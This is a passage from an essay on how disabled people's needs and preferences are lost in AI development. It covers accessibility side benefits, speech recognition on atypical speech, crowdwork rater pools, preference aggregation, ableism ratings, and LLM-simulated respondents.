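His other worry is about quality, and it applies even to features that benefit many other people. The design writer Alex Haagaard, whom Reid cites, points out that a person with a stroller needs only a fairly smooth slope that isn't too steep, while a wheelchair user also needs a level transition at the bottom, with no gap. A city could therefore build ramps that satisfy nearly everyone who uses them but still stop a wheelchair. Captions had a similar problem after broadcasters began captioning widely in the late 1990s, because they were regularly late, wrong or missing in places. These faults matter little to someone in a noisy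 bar who wants the gist of a football match, but a great deal to a deaf viewer with no other way to follow the news. Deaf viewers waited years for better rules.

Side benefits can still help disabled people by winning support for the features they need. A small group with an expensive need seldom gets it met just because its case is right, so it helps to have allies, even ones who want captions only for their own use. Congress evidently thought it worth mentioning that captions would help children and immigrants. Wide use can also bring prices down and make a feature harder to withdraw. Reid himself accepts that the curb-cut effect has helped bring about some essential improvements.

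The reply is right about politics, but it doesn't answer the objection. Advocates can count side benefits as a bonus without making them a condition. Wide support doesn't solve the quality problem either. If a developer surveys everyone who turns on captions, and most of them are in bars, most respondents will say the captions are fine, so the developer has to ask the people who depend on them.

Zong and Elavsky describe a newer version of the problem, in which the other beneficiaries are AI agents. Web developers have begun to publish plain-text copies of their pages for these agents, often under a convention called llms.txt. Blind users have asked for clear text versions of complicated pages for decades, mostly without success. In a 2026 count the paper cites, over 95 percent of the million most-visited pages still had accessibility flaws.

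Zong and Elavsky argue that making pages readable for machines helps blind people less than it seems to. A language model can take in a long document whole, but a person using a screen reader hears it in sequence and needs headings to jump between, links that make sense on their own, and descriptions of pictures. Plain-text files made for models remove much of that structure. Models that can process images directly also give developers less reason to write picture descriptions. A developer might publish the text file and wrongly consider the accessibility work done.

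The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how screen-reader users fare with these files. Its examples from the street are more concrete, and they show both shared benefits and conflict. Makers of self-driving cars pressed for clearer road markings, which also help human drivers at night. Delivery robots need smooth sidewalks and curb cuts, as wheelchair users do, so the robots could strengthen the case for repairs. But in 2019 a robot in Pittsburgh reportedly blocked a wheelchair user who was crossing the road from reaching a curb cut that they both needed at the same moment.

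### Training speech recognition on atypical speech

Speech recognition allows a more direct test of the claim for machine learning. Developers train these systems on recordings with transcripts and measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The systems make more errors on speech that differs from most of the recordings, for example because the speaker has cerebral palsy or a stutter. A researcher can add recordings of such speakers to the training data and then measure how the error rate changes for everyone else.

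In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan at Google took a strong existing speech recognition system and trained it further on about 1,000 hours of speech from people with speech impairments, less than 1 percent of the amount in its original training data. The system then made 33 percent fewer word errors on impaired speech when people read from prompts, and 26 percent fewer when they spoke freely. Its performance on standard benchmarks of typical speech did not decline significantly.

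This helps people with speech impairments but, like the braille sign, has no demonstrated benefit for everyone else. Typical speakers lost nothing measurable, and the researchers did not report any gains for them. People who are hoarse, exhausted or drunk might benefit, but standard benchmarks probably seldom include them. The added data may also have done so little harm because it was a small share of the total. A much larger share could have a different effect, and what a majority loses when training protects a minority is a separate question.

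Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, cite this study as an example of an approach they find too narrow. They argue that engineers mostly treat atypical speech as a defect to detect, correct or accommodate with better data. People can be represented in a data set and still be poorly served by the product, and systems average out the differences between voices without the speakers' input.

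Teleki and colleagues' main case is people who communicate through devices that speak for them. Such a device should sound like its owner, but owners disagree about what that means. Some disabled people want a voice that is audibly disabled, while others prefer a synthetic voice that strangers understand more easily than their own speech. Teleki and colleagues report that when no available voice fits, people settle for the least wrong one, and that some non-binary users have had to adapt a voice made for another gender. An audibly disabled voice has no evident benefit for nondisabled users, so the case for offering it rests on the person who wants to speak with it.

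## Who gives the feedback and who is missing

A preference can influence a reward model only if someone who holds it becomes a rater, finishes the task and has their answers kept in the data. Disabled people's preferences can be lost at each step, before developers decide how to combine conflicting answers. Most of the evidence comes from crowdwork platforms, which are websites where people do small paid tasks such as filling in surveys, labeling pictures or comparing two chatbot responses.

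### Disabled people on crowdwork platforms

Crowdwork ought to suit many disabled people because they can do it at home, at hours they choose, without telling anyone about a disability. Many already do it. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowdwork platform, in October 2020. Of 1,097 usable responses, 181 (16.5 percent) came from people who reported a disability. The paper cites a figure of about 26 percent for American adults overall, so disabled people were underrepresented among the respondents.

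That total is a poor guide to particular access needs. Of those 181 people, 83 reported depression, "bad nerves" or anxiety, while 28 had difficulty hearing and 25 had difficulty seeing even with glasses or contact lenses. Those 25 make up 2.3 percent of all respondents, and probably only some of them use a screen reader. A developer who heard that one rater in six was disabled could easily overestimate how well the pool covers the needs that matter for a text chatbot.

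The survey also reached only people already working on the platform, so it missed anyone the tasks had shut out. For *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017) saved a page from each of 100 survey tasks posted on Mechanical Turk and ran an automatic checker for level A of the web accessibility guidelines. Two passed. In 95 of the 100, the code did not properly identify some of the controls, such as a drop-down menu with no label, so a screen reader could not announce what they were for. Fifty-six had forms without a submit button, which causes trouble for people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse.

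A patient screen-reader user may work out what an unlabeled menu is for and finish the survey despite a failed check. But the researchers also examined 12 transcription tasks by hand and found five that nobody could complete with a keyboard alone. One audio task, which a blind person could have done well, put all its instructions in an image with no text description.

These findings are old and concern surveys and transcription. AI companies now buy much of their feedback through specialist firms, whose rating pages outsiders generally can't inspect. A pairwise comparison needs little more than two texts and two buttons, so it should be easy to make accessible. But drop-down menus are also easy to make accessible, so ease alone doesn't show that the firms have done it.

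### Time limits, quality checks and rejected work

Workers who can use a task page may still run out of time. In Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 40 percent of disabled workers had trouble finishing tasks within the time allowed more often than "sometimes", a fairly large difference from other workers (d = 0.62). In a follow-up survey of 31 of the disabled workers, a man with a neuromuscular disease wrote that he could not click fast enough and usually took twice as long as other people. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers for *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* and also found that completion times often didn't account for disabled people's needs. Time limits would probably be even harder to meet for screen-reader users comparing two long chatbot responses, because they have to listen to both.

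On Mechanical Turk, the requester who posted a task can reject the work and refuse to pay, even if it was finished on time. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, and a low rating shuts the worker out of better tasks. According to *Accessible Crowdwork?*, an earlier study by Zyskowski and colleagues that included a survey of 631 disabled adults, the way requesters organize tasks can harm disabled workers' reputations.

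In Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up, 9 of the 31 workers had lost tasks or pay because a task did not fit their condition. One of the 31, who had depression, PTSD and an anxiety disorder, suspected that requesters had rejected answers because they "were not mainstream". The worker could not know the real reason, but the suspicion is reasonable, because a common quality check drops raters who often disagree with the others. This catches people who click at random, but it would also catch a blind rater who always rejects the paperclip instructions because they are useless to her. Showing raters the same pair twice would help to tell the two apart, since only the random clicker will often contradict himself.

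Developers also use attention checks, which are questions with known answers meant to catch careless raters. A blind rater who is paying attention will still fail a check that depends on the color of a word or on a picture with no text description. How often this happens is unclear.

Sometimes the person analyzing the data removes people from it. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of companies that build AI products, describes a data scientist who found unintelligible recordings in a speech data set. A coworker said that they most likely came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist could not confirm this and had no plan for handling such speech, and so left the recordings out. Anyone who later used that analysis would have seen no sign of these speakers.

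Even projects that seek out disabled people often include them only as a source of data. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) notes that researchers have collected sign language videos, photographs taken by blind people and recordings of stuttered speech from the communities concerned, but that crowdworkers unfamiliar with those communities often do the labeling. Because RLHF trains models on the labels, leaving disabled people out of the labeling matters more than leaving them out of the raw data.

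### What preference datasets balance

Researchers have built public preference datasets partly to correct for narrow rater pools. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people living in 75 countries rated model responses. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, reports that the recruiters matched samples of 300 people in Britain and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset balanced on the same three traits, with 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

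Neither set of quotas covers disability. A sample can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still include nobody who uses a screen reader.

Recording whether raters are disabled would be useful even without a quota. Without that information, nobody can check whether disabled raters chose differently from the rest, or whether a model trained on the data serves them worse. PRISM offers one indirect source of this information, because its participants wrote a few sentences about how they want an AI to behave. A researcher could search these for access needs, though participants may not have thought to mention them.

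### The arithmetic of rare needs

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a particular access need. A random pool of 100 raters has a 90.5 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including nobody with that need. A developer needs about 2,300 raters for a 90 percent chance of including at least one person who has it. A random sample as large as PRISM's would have a 78 percent chance, and one the size of its American sample would have a 26 percent chance.

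One person is also too few to represent everyone with the need. If a developer finds 20 such people and asks which of two responses they prefer, the result has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20)). If 12 of the 20 choose the keyboard instructions, the true share could be from about 38 to 82 percent, so the result wouldn't show which response most of the group prefers. Finding those 20 people by random sampling would take about 20,000 recruits. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take 96 people with the need, or about 96,000 recruits.

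A small sample is more informative when the raters nearly all agree. If all 20 report that they cannot follow the paperclip instructions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of the wider group can't either. Access needs should often produce near-unanimous results, because people who share a need tend to fail at the same thing. Twenty raters may therefore be enough to discover that a response is unusable for the group, but far too few to learn whether the group likes a formal tone.

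Product teams often hear from few disabled people in their user studies. One participant in *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* pointed out that a study of 20 users would include only about two.

### Disabled and nondisabled raters compared

Missing raters would matter little if other people gave the same answers. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) tested whether they do when rating ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit, and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. About two-thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as patronizing praise, and the rest were openly hostile.

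The researchers recruited 130 disabled and 60 nondisabled people through Prolific, another crowdwork platform. Each person rated up to 10 comments for toxicity and, separately, for ableism, on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey defined toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers also scored the comments with four language models and three toxicity classifiers, which are simpler systems that websites use to filter comments. The table gives the average toxicity scores for the ableist comments, and its last two columns show which differences were statistically significant.

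| Rater or system | Average toxicity | Differs from disabled raters | Differs from nondisabled raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | – | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | Yes | No |
| Nondisabled people | 6.01 | Yes | – |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI classifier | 4.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Azure classifier | 3.39 | Yes | Yes |
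| Perspective classifier | 3.34 | Yes | Yes |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point higher than nondisabled raters did, a small to moderate difference (r = 0.24, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). The two groups' averages on the 25 other comments were 2.55 and 2.44, which is not a significant difference, so the disabled raters were not simply harsher about everything.

The sample of comments probably widened the gap. The researchers found much of their material by searching for posts in which disabled people called something ableist, so they selected comments that some disabled people already objected to. A random sample of comments about disability might produce a smaller gap.

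Mixing the groups in realistic proportions would hide most of the gap. If 16.5 percent of a pool were disabled, as on Mechanical Turk, and a developer averaged everyone's scores, the ableist comments would score about 6.2, which is 0.2 points above the nondisabled raters' average and 0.9 below the disabled raters' average. Treviranus's complaint that proportional data still favor the majority is correct here for averaged scores, though other ways of combining the scores give different results.

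The results for the AI systems are less useful now because all four language models date from 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. Three of the models scored the comments significantly lower than disabled raters did, and the researchers could not distinguish those three from nondisabled raters. This is weak evidence that the models agreed with nondisabled raters, because only about three nondisabled people rated each comment. The classifiers' low scores are also hard to interpret. Perspective, for instance, estimates how likely a reader is to call a comment toxic, not how toxic the comment is.

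The averages hide large disagreements over individual comments. Disabled raters gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity of 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60. The models also scored some comments too high. When a commenter protested that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, Claude scored the protest 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters scored it 1.33. A filter that used Claude's score might have removed a complaint about ableism.

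Some disabled raters also knew things that the models' explanations left out. According to one comment, a blind person can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude explained in general terms that the comment misunderstood disability, but a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight and that such headaches don't depend on vision. These raters add information as well as another opinion, and reweighting the other raters' answers would not recover that information.

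### Disabled raters also disagree with each other

A developer might conclude from this that disabled raters should decide what counts as ableist. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate 100 of the same comments, this time from 0 to 10. On average, the Indian raters scored the ableist comments higher than the US raters did, at 7.13 against 6.55 for toxicity and 6.97 against 6.47 for ableism. Both differences were significant, but they were small compared with the differences on particular comments.

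| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| A message telling someone with ADHD that they are a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |

American raters found the question about a partner rude but said it could apply to anyone. Indian raters associated it with the fear that a partner stays out of pity. But many Americans found the two compliments condescending, while Indian raters tended to consider the speaker's intention and took them as encouragement. One Indian participant wrote that life is harder for disabled people and that it is nice to get some recognition for it.

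Each comment received only three to five ratings, so its score is rough. Across all the comments, the two countries' ableism scores had a correlation of 0.55, so they agreed broadly but often differed in detail. The groups differed in more than nationality, because the researchers recruited some of the Indian raters through disability organizations and personal contacts.

Feedback from a pool of disabled Americans would therefore have taught a model to flag remarks that many disabled Indians welcome. The American-built models in the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already rated the ableist comments as more ableist than the Indian raters did. Each model's average score was above 8, compared with the raters' 6.97. Four models built in India mostly scored the comments lower than the Indian raters did, and some denied that depression or autism is a disability.

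The models' errors also went in opposite directions in the two studies. Gemini's average toxicity score was 5.32 in the first, well below that of disabled Americans, while a newer Gemini averaged 8.34 in the second, well above them. The comments and the scale were not identical, but a change of that size suggests that underrating ableism was a problem with particular models in 2024 rather than a lasting feature of AI. The differences between groups of people are likely to last longer.

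### Finding the missing raters

Some of the repairs are easy, such as labeling the form controls, lengthening or removing the time limit, and checking why a rater disagrees before deleting their answers. These come first, because recruiting more disabled raters achieves little if the page or the quality filter then excludes them.

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the population. For disability in general, this is easy. Phutane and colleagues screened for disabled participants on Prolific, whereas a random sample would have needed nearly 800 people to yield 130, assuming the rate of disability found on Mechanical Turk. For a need that affects one person in 1,000, screening is the only practical method, but it works only if somebody has thought to ask about that need. Oversampling gives the group more influence if the developer pools all the answers.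 Statisticians can undo this by giving less weight to each rater from the group, but whether a developer should do so is a separate question.

A specialist rater pool receives only the questions its members are best placed to answer. Phutane and colleagues cite Goyal and co-authors, who found that pools of African American or queer raters improved models that detect toxicity. That evidence comes from other minorities, but the idea seems even better suited to access needs. Screen-reader users can judge whether instructions work without a mouse, and there is little reason to let sighted mouse users outvote them on that point. Somebody still has to decide which questions go to which pool. The comparison with India suggests that a pool labeled "disabled" would be too broad for questions about offense.

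A developer can also pay community organizations to find raters or help design the task. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* describes people who stutter working with researchers on the guidelines for labeling stuttered speech. This gives them a say in what counts as a correct label, unlike raters who only apply someone else's instructions. It is also the remedy closest to Treviranus's co-design. But an organization knows its own members, who may share its outlook, and is unlikely to reach people who have no diagnosis or don't think of themselves as disabled. Even with help from the Indian organizations Vision Empower and Enable India, Phutane and Vashistha found only about a third as many raters in India as in the United States.

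All three remedies give more work to a small number of people. If a platform has 50,000 workers, about 50 of them will have a need found in one person in 1,000. If ten developers each want 20 such raters, they have 200 places to fill, and each of the 50 would have to take part four times on average. The same few people would then shape several companies' models, and developers would mistake those people's personal tastes for the group's.

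The work can also be unpleasant. Phutane and colleagues warned that reading ableist abuse may distress disabled raters, so they let people skip questions, gave them details of mental health services and paid up to $10 for about 15 minutes. Not every company would pay that much, and some might not have to, since a third of the disabled workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey put the lowest fair wage at between $3 and $5 an hour.

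Every remedy also requires people to disclose something about themselves, and they have reason to hesitate. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26 percent fewer positive replies, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. She also describes an American testing organization that sold information about college applicants' disabilities. Removing names from a dataset gives people with rare conditions little protection, because a diagnosis and an age may be enough to identify someone in a small country.

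Developers can better protect users' privacy by asking about needs instead of diagnoses. A user who answers "Do you use a screen reader?" reveals less than one who shares a medical history, and the developer learns more about which responses will work. Trewin suggests going further and building test cases that represent a wide range of disabled people, so that a developer can check a system without knowing which users are disabled. But these tests can cover only the needs that their designers already know about.

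## Learning the values of people with rare needs

A developer that has found raters with rare needs still has to decide what to ask them, and pairwise comparisons collect little information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) points out that they don't show why a rater chose a response or how much the choice mattered. Raters also can't ask for something that neither response offered. For example, a blind rater who picks the response with keyboard instructions can't add that she would also like to know how many times to press Tab.

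### Same choices, different stakes

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't make up for the missing preference intensity. Suppose 50 people use an email program, and each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them. For 49 sighted people, the paperclip instructions are better by 0.01. The fiftieth person is blind, and for her the keyboard instructions are better by 0.9. Giving everyone the keyboard instructions lowers the total value for the 49 sighted people by 0.49 and raises it for her by 0.9, a net gain of 0.41. If the fiftieth person were instead sighted and preferred keyboard shortcuts by 0.01, the same decision would produce a net loss of 0.48. In both groups, 49 of 50 people choose the paperclip instructions, so a developer who sees only the choices can't tell the groups apart.

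Real raters are not perfectly consistent. Standard reward models assume that a rater is more likely to choose a response the better it is for them, so someone who barely cares will often pick the worse one. This inconsistency gives some information about how much raters care, but Halpern and colleagues explain why it isn't enough. On the usual curve, the chance of choosing the better response is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is how much better it is. A gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent, so a rater whom the worse response would harm twice as much produces almost the same data.

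Suppose nine-tenths of a population prefer the paperclip by 0.5 and the rest prefer the keyboard by 10. About 56 percent of choices will go to the paperclip, although the keyboard is better by 0.55 on average. If everyone instead preferred the paperclip by 0.24, it would also get about 56 percent of choices, but it would be the better response. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that, unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can produce identical percentages and differ in which response leaves people better off.

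### Asking slightly more

Halpern and colleagues survey several fixes, each of which works under its own assumptions. One is to ask each rater for two comparisons. With a single comparison per person, an even split can mean nobody cares or two camps care a lot. Suppose 100 raters each judge two similar pairs of keyboard and paperclip instructions. About 50 will pick one of each if they all choose at random, but none will if they belong to two firm camps. In the models Halpern and colleagues describe, two answers per person are enough to work out the mix of rater types in the population.

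Those models assume that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features. This assumption suits tastes, where a friendly tone can make up for a few extra words, but it fits access needs poorly, because friendliness can't make up for instructions that a person is unable to follow.

Another repair is to have raters pick the best of three responses, which also reveals nearly everything about their preferences if certain conditions hold. Suppose a second keyboard response is added to the original pair. If it takes choices almost entirely from the first keyboard response, the people who chose the first one probably needed keyboard instructions and weren't just undecided. But screen-reader users then have to listen to three responses instead of two.

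Developers can also record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. But some raters click slowly or have to listen to both responses, and a developer who compared their times with everyone else's would wrongly conclude that they hardly cared. Comparing each rater's time with their own usual time would remove some of the error.

These results also describe what a developer could learn from unlimited data, which people with a rare need can't provide. A more direct option is to add a button labeled "I couldn't use this response". With one press, raters can report that a response excluded them, as distinct from disliking it. But raters who learn that the button carries extra weight might also press it for responses they merely dislike.

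### Asking for reasons

Free-text answers let people raise things the developer didn't think of. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed what the 1,500 participants in PRISM, the preference dataset described earlier, wrote when asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. Participants could write two to five sentences about the traits they wanted and the behavior they didn't, and their answers averaged 40 words. One researcher recorded which of about 50 values appeared in each answer. A second person independently did the same for a tenth of the answers and agreed with her only moderately.

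Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and every other value was below 25 percent. Those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, while others wanted facts that experts might find unwelcome. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Many people attached conditions that a pairwise comparison can't record, such as that the model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

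The percentages show what came to mind, not how many people want each thing, since respondents may have left out whatever they took for granted. Their choices also differed from their stated wishes. People can't choose the truthful response if they don't know which one it is. In a check of 50 PRISM conversations, the researchers found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the response with the most mistakes.

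The study reveals less about access needs than its material might allow. The researchers did not include disability among the traits they compared, and they deliberately left specific requests about brevity or language style, where many access needs would appear, out of their list of values. One participant asked the model to "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs". The researchers counted this under friendliness, but it could easily be an access need.

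Automatic summaries may lose such requests altogether. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first tried letting a language model build the list of codes by itself. The codes started out sensible but became too broad or repetitive as the model read more answers. A developer with 100,000 comments will be tempted to use a model the same way, and broad codes tend to absorb requests that only one person made.

Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), an autistic researcher interviewed 11 autistic people, showed them how models' advice changed when a prompt mentioned autism, and asked whether they would mention autism in their own prompts. Participants could react to actual advice and explain what was wrong with it. But interviews with 11 people recruited through mailing lists and Reddit can't show how common an objection is.

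Ratings don't capture some of what disabled people know. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers of navigation systems for blind people often treat the widest open space as the best route. But many blind people find their way partly by the objects they pass, so an open space gives them fewer cues. A blind rater comparing two such routes could only choose the less bad one, while an interviewer who asked her how she gets to work would learn that the designers had the wrong goal.

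Tang and colleagues also report that people who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25 percent of the clips in a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. These listeners had paid attention to breathing and pace as well as repeated sounds. Their disagreement suggests that the original labelers missed something, though not necessarily in every disputed clip. Even professionals label stuttering inconsistently, so some disagreement would be expected between any two groups of listeners.

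### Deliberating in groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal et al., 2024) describes a method Google DeepMind researchers developed to get rules for chatbots from communities instead of developers. The researchers recruited 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants first rated six to nine chatbot conversations at home for appropriateness and gave their reasons. They then discussed the same conversations in 90-minute video calls with a moderator and a few others from their own group, and rated them again.

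In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot said the user was probably eligible, but changed its answer after learning that the user had worked as a software engineer for five years. A participant said the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and sent the user to someone who could. Two researchers wrote 38 rules based on comments like this, and outside experts checked the rules against the participants' words. The table compares these rules with those that developers had published for three models.

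| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Being impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Being helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Being humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |

Two features of the method would suit people with rare needs. Nobody voted on the rules, and the researchers included points that only one of the two had noted. The moderator also asked participants in each group's first session what the sample conversations had left out, and the researchers added the answers to the samples for the second session.

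The table is harder to interpret. Bergman and colleagues ran no sessions with people outside the four groups, so the differences may be between ordinary users and developers rather than between marginalized people and the majority. None of the groups was defined by disability. The conversations were mostly about insulting or biased speech, so a participant who can't follow more than three steps at a time would have had little reason to mention that difficulty.

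### Letting the model ask

A model could also question its users directly, and some people want it to. One PRISM participant wrote that an AI should "ask questions to get to know the person communicating with it". If each question depends on the previous answers, ten yes-or-no questions can in theory distinguish 1,024 profiles, enough to identify a need that one person in 1,000 has. But that need has to be in the model's list of profiles already, and ten questions are a lot to answer before learning how to attach a file. Asking only whether the user wants keyboard instructions would help more here.

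A model that asks users about their needs can also influence their answers. A dyslexic user who wants shorter paragraphs may say yes when asked if they would like "something simpler", and then receive less information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or has shaped what they want. Open-ended questions and a profile that the user can read and correct reduce this risk but don't remove it.

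### Making the questions usable

Richer methods take more effort from participants, and the most from some of the people with rare needs. Someone who writes ten words a minute with a communication device would need four minutes to write an average PRISM answer, while the median participant finished the whole survey in 13. In a group video call, the conversation would often move on before they finished a sentence. Sending the questions in advance and letting people prepare answers for the device to read out both help. Having a moderator who keeps their turn open while they write is just as important.

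People who tire quickly face a similar problem with STELA's two hours of reading and discussion. Splitting the work into short sessions that they can stop and resume would help. The researcher should also vary the order of the questions so that the same ones don't always come last, when people are tired.

Easy-to-read text is trickier. A researcher can simplify the question without much harm, but simplifying the chatbot's response changes what the rater is judging. A rater's difficulty reading the response is a finding in itself, and pictures, plain wording or a practical test, such as asking the rater to attach the file, can help reveal it. A practical test also guards against error when respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, as some do.

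Some people make decisions with a supporter, who explains the options and helps them express a view. The supporter isn't meant to decide for them, but a paraphrase can easily favor one option. Banning supporters would make the data look cleaner, but it would exclude the people who rely on them. The researcher can instead ask the supporter to read the response aloud unchanged before explaining it, and record which words came from whom.

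### When carers answer instead

A carer who answers for someone, instead of helping them answer, can misrepresent what that person wants. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes how this has happened to autistic people. Many wanted accommodations and less stigma, but carers and relatives tended to advocate medical treatment, and their view prevailed. They may have been sincere, but carers see the difficulties from outside and have needs of their own. A parent asked about a chatbot, for example, may care most about safety when the user cares most about privacy.

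People who work closely with a community can't always speak for it. Developers of sign language AI often measure their systems against hearing interpreters. Tang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10 percent could fully understand the interpreters on television, who usually followed Chinese grammar.

Carers are better at reporting what they can observe, such as whether a person finished a task or gave up. When someone has no reliable way to communicate, carers may be the only people to ask. The developer should then label the answers as a carer's, keep them separate from self-reports, and check them against how the person responds when using the system.

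### Simulated disabled respondents

Since raters with rare needs are scarce and expensive, some developers will want to use language models to imitate them. Wang and colleagues tested the idea with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. They asked members of a group to answer questions as themselves, and asked non-members to answer as they imagined a member would. They then checked which set of answers the models' imitations were closer to.

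When a model described what it is like to have impaired vision in America, its answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The result was weaker on political questions, at 27 of 48, and the different measures overlap. The pattern was also less consistent when the model took the role of a person with ADHD. In one revealing answer about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of a person with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

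Wang and colleagues' explanation is that text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and a sighted person may well have written a passage that mentions blind people. Training also rewards the most likely wording, so a model's answers vary less than people's do. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered about three of five possible positions. Raising the setting that makes output more random made the answers nonsensical before they were as varied as people's.

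Newer tests have found similar results, although companies have since replaced most of the models tested. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models write social media posts as disabled people and compared them with 1,250 real Reddit posts. Software that scores emotional tone rated at least 96 percent of each model's posts as positive, but 53 percent of the real ones as negative. Words such as "journey" and "grateful" were more common in the models' posts, while the real posts more often mentioned jobs, pain and doctors. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since people often go to Reddit when something is wrong and about a sixth of the real posts came from a forum on depression. Even so, GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of depression when told to play a depressed person. A developer who surveyed these personas might conclude that disabled users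 want encouragement more than help with a benefits claim.

Models can also get facts wrong. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared how three models and people in Spain responded to 28 statements about autism, and found that the models repeated myths more often. The study recruited partly through university networks, so its participants may have been unusually well informed.

Other studies cast doubt on simulated respondents in general. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with real American survey data across more than 70,000 answers. Giving the models a respondent's background did not clearly improve their answers overall and often made them less accurate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which had models play students with ADHD, suggests that simulations may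 be least reliable for partial, borderline profiles, which are also the most common.

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that models playing people from different social groups varied plausibly in the preferences they stated, but not in how they solved problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on college entrance questions when playing poorer people than when playing richer ones, the reverse of the real pattern. This is a particular problem for access needs, because a model playing someone who loses track of instructions after three steps might describe the difficulty convincingly and then follow all twelve steps of a task.

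Simulation still has some uses. Wang and colleagues accept it for pilot studies and for finding unusual cases, where random personas produced as much variety as demographic labels. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model drafts an editable set of assumptions about how a neurodivergent person might use an interface. Designers can inspect the assumptions and see their effects in a task. *NeuroDivSim* states that the tool doesn't speak for neurodivergent people or replace their participation.

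### People who ask for little

Real people's answers can mislead too. Someone who has only ever had poor service may ask for little and be satisfied with little. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Tang and colleagues quote the deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder, who notes that many deaf people have dealt with low-quality interpreting all their lives. When they see a computer-generated signer, they may treat it as "another signing style they'll have to put up with". If they rate it four out of five, a developer will take the rating as approval and see no reason to improve the signer.

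Tang and colleagues conclude that user feedback isn't enough to evaluate sign language AI, and that the team also needs experts in linguistics and interpreting. Relying on experts is reasonable for questions such as whether the signing is grammatical, but it becomes more worrying when they start deciding what deaf people would want if they knew better.

Disabled people have experienced a lot of paternalism. Inventors have repeatedly promoted gloves that turn hand shapes into English letters. Deaf people objected strongly, pointing out that signing also depends on the face. Outsiders can also mistake a considered preference for low expectations. Many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep their repeated sounds. Their reasons include making stuttering normal and keeping it as part of who they are, but a well-meaning developer might think they had given up on sounding fluent.

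Everyone's preferences adapt to circumstances, so adaptation alone is no reason to overrule anyone. Sighted people also like the paperclip icon because they are used to it. If developers discount only disabled people's preferences for this reason, they hold disabled people to a standard they apply to no one else.

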